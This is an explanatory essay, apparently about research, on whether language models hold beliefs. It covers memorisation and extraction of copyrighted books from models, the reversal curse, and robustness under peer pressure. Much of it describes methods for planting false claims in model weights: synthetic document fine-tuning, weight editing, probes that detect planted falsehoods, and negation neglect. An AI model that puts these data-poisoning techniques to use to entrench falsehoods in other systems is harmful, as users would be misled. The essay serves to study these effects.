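In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed that beliefs combine freely with one another in inference, unlike the grammatical rules that people follow without being able to state them. Suppose your brain uses a rule *r* to process English, and you believe that if *r* is a rule of English, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though your brain contains the information you would need. If you believed that *r* was a rule, you probably would draw that conclusion.

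Stich's other mark of belief was conscious access, which typically lets people report what they believe. Reports are little help with a language model, because it can easily report a sentence it has only memorised. Inference is a better test. We could tell the cake model that Marta's oven runs 50 degrees hotter than its dial shows and ask where she should set the dial. If the model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, it should answer 400°F.

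Real beliefs pass this test only to a degree, because people often fail to put together two things they believe, especially if they learned them years apart. One missed inference therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the belief.

### Is a language model a library?

A library can hold one book that says the Earth is flat and another that says it is round without contradicting itself, because it stores claims without believing them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors describe language models as a "cultural technology" that, like a library, passes on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald develop this comparison into a view they call bibliotechnism, which adds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

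On this view, the text a model produces has meaning only as a photocopy does. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because an author once used it to refer to him, even if the copier made the page by accident. One objection is that language models write sentences that nobody has written before.

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can answer this objection. A simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had written it before, but it has a meaning, which comes from the copied words and the grammar the program preserved. They argue that a language model does something similar on a larger scale, because training on intelligible text leads it to produce intelligible text. Producing a new sentence therefore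 doesn't show that the model believes it.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, no text in its training data uses that name for him. In a stronger version, a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no earlier author could have referred to them.

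A defender of the library comparison has to find a human intention that gives these names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look:

- The people who rated the model's answers in post-training might supply it, but a model without that training could probably do the task too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to. But another team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
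- The user might intend the new name to refer to whomever the text describes. But the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had happened to generate the prompt.
- The reader might supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald find this reply the most promising, but in its simple form it also gives meaning to a sentence that the wind happens to trace in sand. A refined version requires that readers gain knowledge from the text, which excludes the wind but seems to include a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before it rains.

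If the model has beliefs and intentions, it is easy to explain how "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, because the model can intend the name to refer to him. This argument for beliefs and intentions is an inference to the best explanation, and it depends on intuitions about what such names mean, which a critic could reject. It also wouldn't solve the cake puzzle, because an intention formed in one conversation doesn't show which of the claims in its weights the model believes. A librarian has beliefs, but she can still quote a book without having an opinion on what it says.

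### Measuring verbatim memorisation

The clearest form of memory in the weights is text that a model can reproduce word for word. Early work, summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), extracted hundreds of passages of training text from models. Later studies found that larger models memorise more, and that models more readily memorise passages that are repeated often in the training data.

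A simple test for memorisation gives a model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues with the original words. But some text is easy to predict. A model can continue "Preheat the oven to 350" with "degrees" without having memorised any particular cookbook. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares passages from the training data with similar passages that were not in it. The model cannot have memorised the second set, so the probabilities it gives them show how well it can predict such text without memorisation. A clearly higher probability for a training passage is evidence that the model memorised it.

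The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.29, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the threshold for counting a passage from a book as memorised was sometimes that low. Nobody could sample from the model often enough to see such a passage, so the paper calls memorised text "extractable" only if a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it.

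Exact matching also misses memorised passages that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allows up to five edits and finds such passages, generally more of them in larger models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books and recovered two almost in full from one commercial model.

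None of these measures depends on whether the model treats the text as true. Also, not every correct recall is verbatim memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly, which usually succeeds only if the wording of the question changes little. One of its examples asks for the technical name of the argument from ignorance. No person or model could work out that name without having met it, so any system that answers correctly must be recalling something. Whether the system also believes the answer depends on whether it can use what it recalls.

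One way to find out is to change the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this with mathematics problems that models sometimes answer correctly without showing any working. If the researchers change a number in a way that should change the answer, a model that has memorised the solution may still give the old one. They also reword the problems, and a model that relies on the original wording may then fail. For the cake model, we could replace "cake" with "meringue", which needs a much cooler oven, and see whether the model still answers 450°F.

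But memorisation can be more flexible than this test assumes. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, models can patch memories together from passages that only partly overlap. A model that has seen a sentence in dozens of versions may therefore pass the test from memory, even when the wording changes considerably. Failure is also ambiguous. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that models often store facts they can't recall in a given context, and that reasoning before answering helps them retrieve those facts.

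### When "A is B" does not give "B is A"

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which language models that have learned a fact in one direction often can't produce it in the other. For example, a model learns that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, a case that *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats. A person who understands what mothers and sons are could easily make this inference.

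The phrase "A is B" is misleading because swapping the terms doesn't always give a true statement. Every spaniel is a dog, but not every dog is a spaniel. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes the problem more carefully. Training presents a fact A*R*B, where *R* is a relation such as "has as mother", and the test asks for A given B and the inverse relation, *R*⁻¹, here "has as son". A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the fact the model learned supports the reversed answer.

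Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether the problem persists. They trained fairly small models, of up to 4 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". Many facts appeared in both directions, so the models could have learned that the relation was reversible, but the test facts appeared in only one direction. After ordinary next-token training, the models still scored close to 0% on reversed questions about the test facts.

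When the researchers instead hid words anywhere in a sentence and trained the model to fill them in, accuracy rose to between 16.7% and 100%, depending on the method and the facts. But the gain depended on training the model to produce A from B. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell back to 0% on all three sets of facts where they could run the comparison.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the successful models' activations and found little sign that the models now stored one fact they could retrieve in either direction. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In one kind of model, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The results suggest that the models had stored the reverse as a separate entry, although the classifier could detect only linear patterns and might have missed a more complicated link.

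A rival explanation is that the models understand inverse relations but have learned facts in an order that makes them hard to retrieve. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled data that separates word order from meaning. Training on both orders almost removed the difference in accuracy. The explanation also fits the fact that models generalise more flexibly from text in their context than from knowledge in their weights. If the sentence about Tom Cruise's mother is in the prompt, the model can use it directly without having to retrieve the fact from its weights.

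A printed telephone directory has the same limitation. You can easily look up Mrs Okafor's number by her name, but it is very hard to find her name from the number. Someone who uses the directory may still believe every entry in it, so a model's failure to reverse a fact doesn't prove that the model doesn't believe it.

Still, the failure suggests that the models in these experiments store facts more like sentences in a list than like features on a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison to describe two ways a mind might represent the world. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every river at once, but when you change one sentence in a list, somebody has to work out which other sentences need changing. Larger models that can reverse familiar facts may have learned to relate the two directions, or their training text may have included both.

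### Checking related facts

A broader test of integration is whether a model knows the facts that surround an answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can give the same answer every time, which is commonly taken as a sign that it is sure, and still change that answer when given misleading context. The study used 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open-weight model, had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When the researchers added misleading context, such as several other AI agents agreeing on another Brazilian mathematician, Jacob Palis, accuracy on the 995 questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

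Xu and colleagues propose that a robust belief comes with correct answers to related questions, while an isolated memory does not. They built a set of 2,000 questions with an average of about eight related facts each, such as things one would have to know first, things that follow from the answer, and other facts on the same topic. Their score, neighbour-consistency belief, is

S_NCB = p̂* × (p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂ₘ)^(1/*m*)

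Here p̂* is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p̂₁ to p̂ₘ are the shares for the *m* related questions. The exponent 1/*m* turns the product into a geometric mean, so that a fact doesn't get a low score just because it has many related questions. Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets four related questions right 90%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The ordinary average of the four is 0.68, but the score is only 0.50, because one low value reduces a geometric mean more than it reduces an ordinary average.

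The researchers then tested four models on questions they had answered correctly every time. In some tests, other agents gave the wrong answer, as in Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, where people went along with a group's obvious mistakes. In others, the context included a false report from a source whose credibility varied. With a single piece of interference from other agents, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% for the 35% of facts with the highest scores, and by 23% to 29% for the 35% with the lowest. The gap did not clearly shrink as model size increased from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

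So the neighbours predict something that repeated answers miss. But changing an answer under pressure isn't always a sign of weak belief. If several apparently independent witnesses disagree with you about a minor official's name, it may be reasonable to defer to them. Cases where the interference gave no reason to change are more revealing. In some tests, the other agents said only true things about the wrong person, as if someone talked about Leibniz before a question whose answer is Newton. A model that then answers "Leibniz" has been distracted, since nobody argued for that answer.

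The models also recovered some of their accuracy when the researchers asked them to reconsider. For the low-scoring facts in Qwen3-30B, this reduced the drop in accuracy under peer pressure from 28.8% to 16.0%. Where the model recovered, it evidently still had the right answer available, and the pressure had changed only its first answer. Reasoning before the first answer helped less reliably, and in one model it increased the drop from 25.7% to 31.6%.

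Xu and colleagues also tried to make new knowledge more robust. They taught a model 100 facts it hadn't known and trained it to give the same answer regardless of what text came before the question. Its average accuracy under interference was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. This makes the answers more stable, but we also want beliefs to change in response to good evidence. A model that has learned to give one answer in every context might keep it despite such evidence, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could entrench false claims in this way.

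### The same answer with different evidence behind it

How much a belief should change in response to new evidence depends on the evidence already behind it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this for beliefs that models form from text in their context, using coin tosses because the right answer is easy to calculate.

Suppose an observer begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is

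*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If the observer has seen one head in two tosses, *p* is 2/4, or 0.5. If she has seen twenty heads in forty, *p* is 21/42, which is also 0.5. Now the coin lands heads once more. In the first case *p* rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and in the second it rises only to 22/43, or 0.51. The two beliefs had the same content, meaning what they predicted at that moment, but different weight, meaning how many new observations they were worth. (This weight has nothing to do with the weights of a neural network.)

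To measure the weight of a model's belief, the researchers showed it old evidence, added new tosses and asked for a new prediction. They did this with many combinations of old and new evidence and fitted the formula

*p*_post = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ

The prediction after the new tosses is *p*_post. The proportion of heads in the old evidence is π, and the proportion in the new tosses is κ. The number *a* measures how strongly the old evidence still affects the prediction, *S* measures how strongly the new tosses affect it, and *c* is a constant. The weight is then

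*w* = *m* · *a* / *S*

where *m* is the number of new tosses. For the ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82, or about 0.78, and *S* is 16/82, or about 0.20. The ratio of *a* to *S* is exactly 4, so *w* is 16 × 4 = 64, the number of tosses behind the old belief.

An ideal observer would give the same weight to an ordered list of 64 coin flips as to a summary that gives only the number of heads and tails. Li and colleagues tested both formats on nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Depending on the model, the 64 flips had as much influence as 20 to 53 flips would have on an ideal observer when listed, and 9 to 151 when summarized. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

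The wording of the question also mattered. In the largest model, the same summary counted for as much as 9 observations when the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and as much as 25 when they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would answer both questions from one belief.

The researchers also paired records with summaries that had led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran on their own computers, the two estimates moved by clearly different amounts. In four of these, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one, but in the fifth, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far. A developer who replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space therefore can't correct for the change with one fixed adjustment.

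Reasoning removed most of the difference. When three of the models could reason before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a prediction from the total. The 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. The models relied on what they had written even when it was wrong. One miscounted 27 heads as 26 and answered accordingly. Another made 183 miscounts that would change the answer, and its answer followed the miscount in 179 of those cases.

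Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and estimate the weight again by rereading the text. They tested this by hiding the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from the part of one model that produced the prediction. The model had already processed the later tosses with the earlier ones in view, so it could have kept a running total. But the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its earlier value, and the weight fell to 29%.

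They also changed a model's prediction directly with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. The vector represented the difference between records with many heads and records with few. In two models of 8 billion parameters, it changed the prediction about as much as a real record would. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the change in place, so the new evidence removed it.

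The result didn't hold in every model. When the researchers applied the vector at sixteen positions in Qwen3.8-27B, 40% of the change remained after the new tosses, more than the 29% that remained after a real record. Most of that model's layers carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of attending to each earlier token, which might explain the difference. But the model is also newer, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

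People don't always remember the evidence for their beliefs. Most of us couldn't say where we learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but we would still want good evidence before we stopped believing it. How firmly we hold a belief still partly reflects the evidence we had for it. Li and colleagues found little sign of this in beliefs that models form in context. They didn't test beliefs that come from training, which have no text in the context to reread and may behave differently.

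### What a good memoriser could pass

A system that could store and look up any number of facts, but couldn't draw inferences, would do well on several of these tests. It could answer a reworded question if it had stored enough versions of it. It could reverse a fact if it had stored both directions, which may be all that Coda-Forno and colleagues' successful models did. It could get a high neighbour-consistency score by storing the eight related facts separately. It might even resist peer pressure better than people do, because it would look up the same answer whatever the other agents said.

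It would fail the coin test. There are about 18 billion billion possible sequences of 64 tosses, too many for any training data to include more than a tiny fraction, and the test then adds more tosses. The pictures in Lederman and Mahowald's example would also be a problem for it if they were really new. But these tests use information in the context, so they can show that a model reasons about what it has just read, but not whether it believes what it stored in training.

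To test a stored claim, we have to combine it with something the model can't have seen before. The question about Marta's oven does this, especially if we choose the dial's error at random. A lookup system has no entry for an oven that runs 37 degrees too hot, so a model that answers 413°F has used 450°F as a premise, whether or not it also remembers a sentence containing that temperature.

Models that reason in writing complicate this, because they can recite a stored sentence and then work from it, as Li and colleagues' models did with their counts. But models can also recite many sentences that they don't work from, such as the nursery rhyme about the cow and the moon. Suppose the cake model can recite one recipe for baking at 350°F and another for baking at 450°F. The temperature it uses for Marta's oven, without being told which recipe to trust, is better evidence of what it believes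 than either recitation.

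## When training plants a fact, does the model come to believe it?

We rarely know how a claim got into an ordinary model's weights. The training text may have repeated it thousands of times or never stated it, and may have included corrections. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a false claim that the model doesn't yet accept. They train a copy of the model on the claim and compare the copy with the original. If the copy writes code that sets an oven to 450°F and the original's code sets it to 350°F, the new training caused the difference.

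The comparison doesn't settle what the training produced, which could be a memorised sentence, a habit of saying "450°F" or a belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth, which is how far a planted claim behaves like the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining. They used 24 false claims in four classes, according to how plausible the claims were likely to seem. (A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.)

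| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

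The cake claim is one of the egregious ones. The full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

### Three ways to plant a claim

The most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents that all take the claim to be true. Slocum and colleagues did this in five steps:

1. They wrote a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It gives background and settles side questions, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the Earth's year.
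2. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then came up with ideas for each type and wrote the documents, which were about 500 tokens long.
3. A model criticised and revised every document. One round of revision strengthened the resulting belief, but a second round didn't help.
4. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put the same short tag at the top of each synthetic document, without training the model to produce the tag. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
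5. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, to predict the next token of these texts, as in pretraining. They left its original weights alone and trained a small set of additional ones, known as a LoRA adapter.

SDF trains the model on documents such as articles and textbook pages, and doesn't reward it for telling users that cakes bake at 450°F. A model that gives this answer in conversation has therefore carried it over from a different kind of text. This makes a trained preference for the answer less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

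Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other methods. One was prompting, which puts the claim in the model's context and leaves the weights unchanged. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective one.

The third method, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It treats part of one layer as a lookup table, in which the activations for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, act as a key that retrieves "350°F". AlphaEdit calculates a change to the weights that makes the same key retrieve "450°F" but should not alter the layer's response to 20,000 Wikipedia passages. The method suits short facts better than longer stories, which the researchers had to break into single sentences. Sentences short enough to edit cleanly often left out the context that connected them.

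In variations on SDF, removing inconsistencies with the universe context and stating the claim more directly both helped a great deal, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. The paraphrases seem to have taught the models to recite the claim more than to use it.

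### Using the claim

A model that gives the planted answer could be reciting it, pretending to believe it or believing it. For the cake claim, we would expect roughly the following:

| Test | Reciting | Pretending | Believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what temperature cakes bake at | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| Write code for a smart oven | Probably 350°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| Answer after a warning about false training | Unclear | Probably 350°F | 450°F, perhaps with less confidence |
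| Answer when a mistake would hurt someone | Unclear | Probably 350°F | 450°F |

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test to measure generality, which is whether the model applies the claim outside direct questions. Downstream tasks, such as the oven code, give the model a practical job in which the claim matters. Questions about causal implications concern a consequence of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs, without mentioning the claim itself. Fermi estimates, such as the one about bakeries' maintenance costs, are rough calculations built from a chain of guesses. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

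SDF and prompting both did well on these tests, but less well on the practical tasks when the claims were egregious. Direct editing did poorly, and edited models often picked up one part or consequence of a claim but not a coherent whole. The SDF models also gave the planted answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their training documents were in English.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is applying a claim or just bringing it up. One SDF model had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices related by the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, it recommended them and cited Dr Elena Marconi, who exists only in the planted story. The claim supported the advice, as a belief would, but the model also repeated names and figures from its training documents. A model that had memorised the story and recalled it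 unusually easily might have done the same. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF makes planted topics come up more often, even in answers to distantly related questions, and that the tag and the web pages reduced this without removing it. An estimate of oven maintenance is better evidence of belief if the model works out a new figure from the higher temperature.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a much larger gap between stating a planted claim and using it. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In a second test, the models answered seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a simple program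 used the answers to pick the capital from eight cards. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after training on true statements.

The program can correct one wrong answer, which hides some of the models' errors but doesn't explain the whole gap. The smallest model favoured the false capital every time in the direct comparison, but only 42.4% of the time on a single question that separated the two capitals, compared with about 27% to 29% after true training.

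A correct direct answer can be misleading too. In two small models trained on half as many statements, the true capital still came out ahead in 15 of 33 cases. Yet for one model, those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and for the other, 12 of 18. In the smaller model, the false training had reduced a huge lead for the true capital to a very slight one. A question that shows only which answer is ahead would miss this change, which could greatly affect what the model does next.

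Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used SDF to plant a broader claim and found effects far from the training text. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about how people use AI assistants. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The copies then played a game in which a player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to someone else. The amount sent is tripled, and the recipient may return some of it. The copy trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a player with a record of exploiting people, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. This fits a belief about people's motives better than a general reluctance to part with money.

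However, when the recipient was a user of AI assistants who had a record of generosity, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent $3.70 and the copy trained on documents about helpful users sent about $8.60, even though both expected to get back similar amounts. The documents may therefore have changed more than the model's expectations.

Varied documents may be one reason Kumar and colleagues' claim spread further than Tian and Rizoiu's. But the experiments also used different models, and the claims differ in plausibility. Every model was trained on text stating that Paris is the capital of France, while most people's motives for using AI are much less settled.

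### Holding on under pressure

A planted claim could affect how a model does many tasks, and the model could still abandon it as soon as someone questioned it. To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

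The SDF models kept most of their planted claims in all three tests, apart from some egregious ones, while the prompted models often abandoned theirs. One claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, though they had rejected it. After the warning, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When asked to find what was false in a text containing this claim, the SDF model disputed the date a six-week ban took effect but not the result of the vote.

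This is weak evidence of belief. Nobody can work out how Kansas voted by reasoning alone, and the warning didn't say which claim was false. If the planted result has replaced the real one, the model has no way to correct it, whether it believes the result or has only stored it. The test is fairer for claims such as the inverse cube law, which conflict with a great deal of other knowledge, and SDF models gave up those claims most often.

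Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B and varied how much it reasoned before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example about cakes, it still answered 450°F after mentioning that 350°F is common advice, which shows that SDF hadn't erased the correct figure. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training may not teach models to question firmly held beliefs, in which case future models could do better.

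New evidence had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the SDF models accepted their planted claims much less often. The original model was similarly easy to mislead. When a search result supported a false claim, the model often accepted it, even though it otherwise rejected the claim.

The SDF models resisted a vague warning and gave way to a detailed report, much as a person might. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, so this pattern is a better sign of belief than resistance alone, although the original model's reaction suggests that these models trust search results too readily. Slocum and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a risk for anyone who wants a planted belief to last.

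### What the activations show

If a model says that cakes bake at 450°F but internally represents the claim as false, that would be evidence that the model doesn't believe it. Slocum and colleagues first trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements unrelated to the planted claims, such as one about whether a Colombian airline is a company or a plant. They counted a claim as successfully planted only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false. SDF and prompting both did well on this test, except with the most egregious claims.

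The prompting result makes the test less convincing. Prompted models often dropped a claim when challenged, even though the probe classified it as true. The probe may have detected what a model was treating as true in its current context, including a claim it was only playing along with.

They then tried a harder test they call adversarial probing, which looks for any direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Without the planted truths as a control, a probe could have succeeded just by recognising material from synthetic documents.

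The linear probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but they did not distinguish eight claims from genuine knowledge: all five about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. These eight were also the easiest to plant, since little or nothing in the earlier training contradicted them.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. A historian may remember which facts she learned last week and be just as sure of them as of the rest. The researchers broke one adversarial probe down into simpler features of the activations to see what it had relied on. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something seemed. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the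 probe may have detected their tone. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, an SDF model often named the planted claim.

A similar test could use behaviour instead of activations. Researchers could plant 100 false claims, train the model to tell 50 of them from true ones, and see whether it could then pick out the other 50. If it could, something in the model would still distinguish the planted claims from true ones, even if the model had never shown this in conversation.

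### Believing it in one task and not in another

The model that learned the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to critique a text containing the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

One explanation is that each task brought out a different stored answer. A parent may stop her children from swimming after lunch and still tick "myth" for the same advice in a quiz. She remembers both claims, and the situation determines which one she uses. On this view, it would be misleading to say simply that the model believes the law or that it doesn't.

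A single degree of belief could also produce both results, because the request for a critique told the model that the text contained something false. Suppose that the text makes five independent claims. The model has credence 0.7 in the inverse cube law and 0.99 in each of the other four. In a physics problem it should use the law, which it thinks is probably right. But if it learns that exactly one of the five claims is false, the probability that the law is the false one is

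(0.3 × 0.99⁴) / (0.3 × 0.99⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.99³) ≈ 0.91

The model should therefore pick out the law as the error, even though it believed the law a moment earlier. We could separate the two explanations by asking for a critique without saying that there is an error, or by including an error unrelated to gravity.

Partial belief is probably only part of the explanation. In another test, the researchers showed the models the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely to be right. The SDF models again did badly at defending egregious claims, although nobody had told them which account was wrong. Reading the correct account may have made them recall what they had learned in pretraining.

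A planted claim can also survive in part. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The trained models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Some of the accounts repeated the false claim about arrests but left out the number, so they weren't simple recitation of the posts.

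### Passing the tests by pretending

A model can act as though a claim is true because it was told to pretend. Slocum and colleagues gave a model a description of a world in which a false claim was true, told it that the description was false, and instructed it to pretend otherwise. The model scored well on both open and multiple-choice questions about the claim, so a high score on either kind of question can't establish that a model believes it.

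A model prompted with a flat statement of something absurd may treat it as a cue to role-play. If so, there was little reason to think the prompted models believed what they were told, and they are more useful as a check on the tests. They passed all three tests of generality and the standard truth probe, so none of those tests is enough to show that an SDF model believes its planted claim.

The pretending model did much worse when the researchers told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also tended to stop pretending when a false answer would cause real harm, whereas the SDF models mostly kept their subtle claims and their claims about events before the cutoff. If someone is about to eat a poisonous mushroom, a model that is pretending the mushroom is safe has a reason to stop pretending, unlike a model that believes it is safe.

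The result of the mushroom test depends on the model's preferences as well as its beliefs. A model could keep pretending because it didn't care about the user or because it thought the user was part of the fiction. A very cautious model might warn the user even if it was fairly confident that the mushroom was safe. Sticking to a false claim despite possible harm is good evidence of belief only if the model reliably avoids harm when it knows the facts.

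### Learning claims that the text marks as false

If models weighed training documents as evidence, a document labeled false should have little effect. Slocum and colleagues added a note to the top of every synthetic document saying that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. Another version also listed exactly which parts were false. The notes made training less effective at implanting the egregious claims but made little or no difference for the others. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the documents were false.

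*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes later work by Mayne and colleagues, who established the effect more firmly and named it Negation Neglect. In one of their main examples, they trained models on 10,000 documents describing how the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre sprint at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with a strongly worded statement that none of this had happened, but the models still came to accept that he had won.

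Penman repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and several sets of claims. After training on documents with warnings, the model identified the claims as fictional in about 9% of its answers. For the Sheeran story, it did so in 22% of its answers, whether or not the documents included warnings.

The failure seems to come from how the model learns rather than from an inability to understand the warnings. When the same documents are in its context, the model readily treats them as false. Training, however, mostly raises the probability of tokens that describe Sheeran's victory as an ordinary fact. Penman suggests that the warnings may have little influence because they make up so little of the text. According to Mayne and colleagues, the weights could in principle store the story as false, but that arrangement is unstable and further training eventually undoes it.

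Two experiments show that a model can learn the content of a false claim without accepting it. In the first, Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with conversations in which the assistant was told to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model stopped giving the false answers. They suggest training had strengthened a role the model could stop playing.

In the second, Penman changed the learning process. For each document, training calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight. Penman trained small networks, called Goggles, to alter the gradients so that the model would answer like one that knew the documents were fiction. The documents no longer carried any warning, but the model identified the claims as fictional in 76% to 94% of its answers, depending on the set, and could still reproduce the details of the stories. This looks like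 memorised content without belief, although tests like the smart oven would also have to show that the stories don't influence what the model does.

### Does training text count as evidence?

An ideal reasoner updates its credence in a claim by Bayes' rule, which we can write in terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the text if the claim is true / probability of the text if it is false)

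In some ways, SDF models behave as this rule suggests. Claims that were more plausible initially are easier to plant. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most measures (*r*² near 0.6). Training on more documents also has more effect. Models usually began to accept a claim with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but egregious claims needed more.

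Even weak evidence can add up under this rule. Suppose the initial odds of a claim are 1 to 999, and each document is only 1.001 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Then 10,000 independent documents multiply the odds by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, which makes the claim very probably true.

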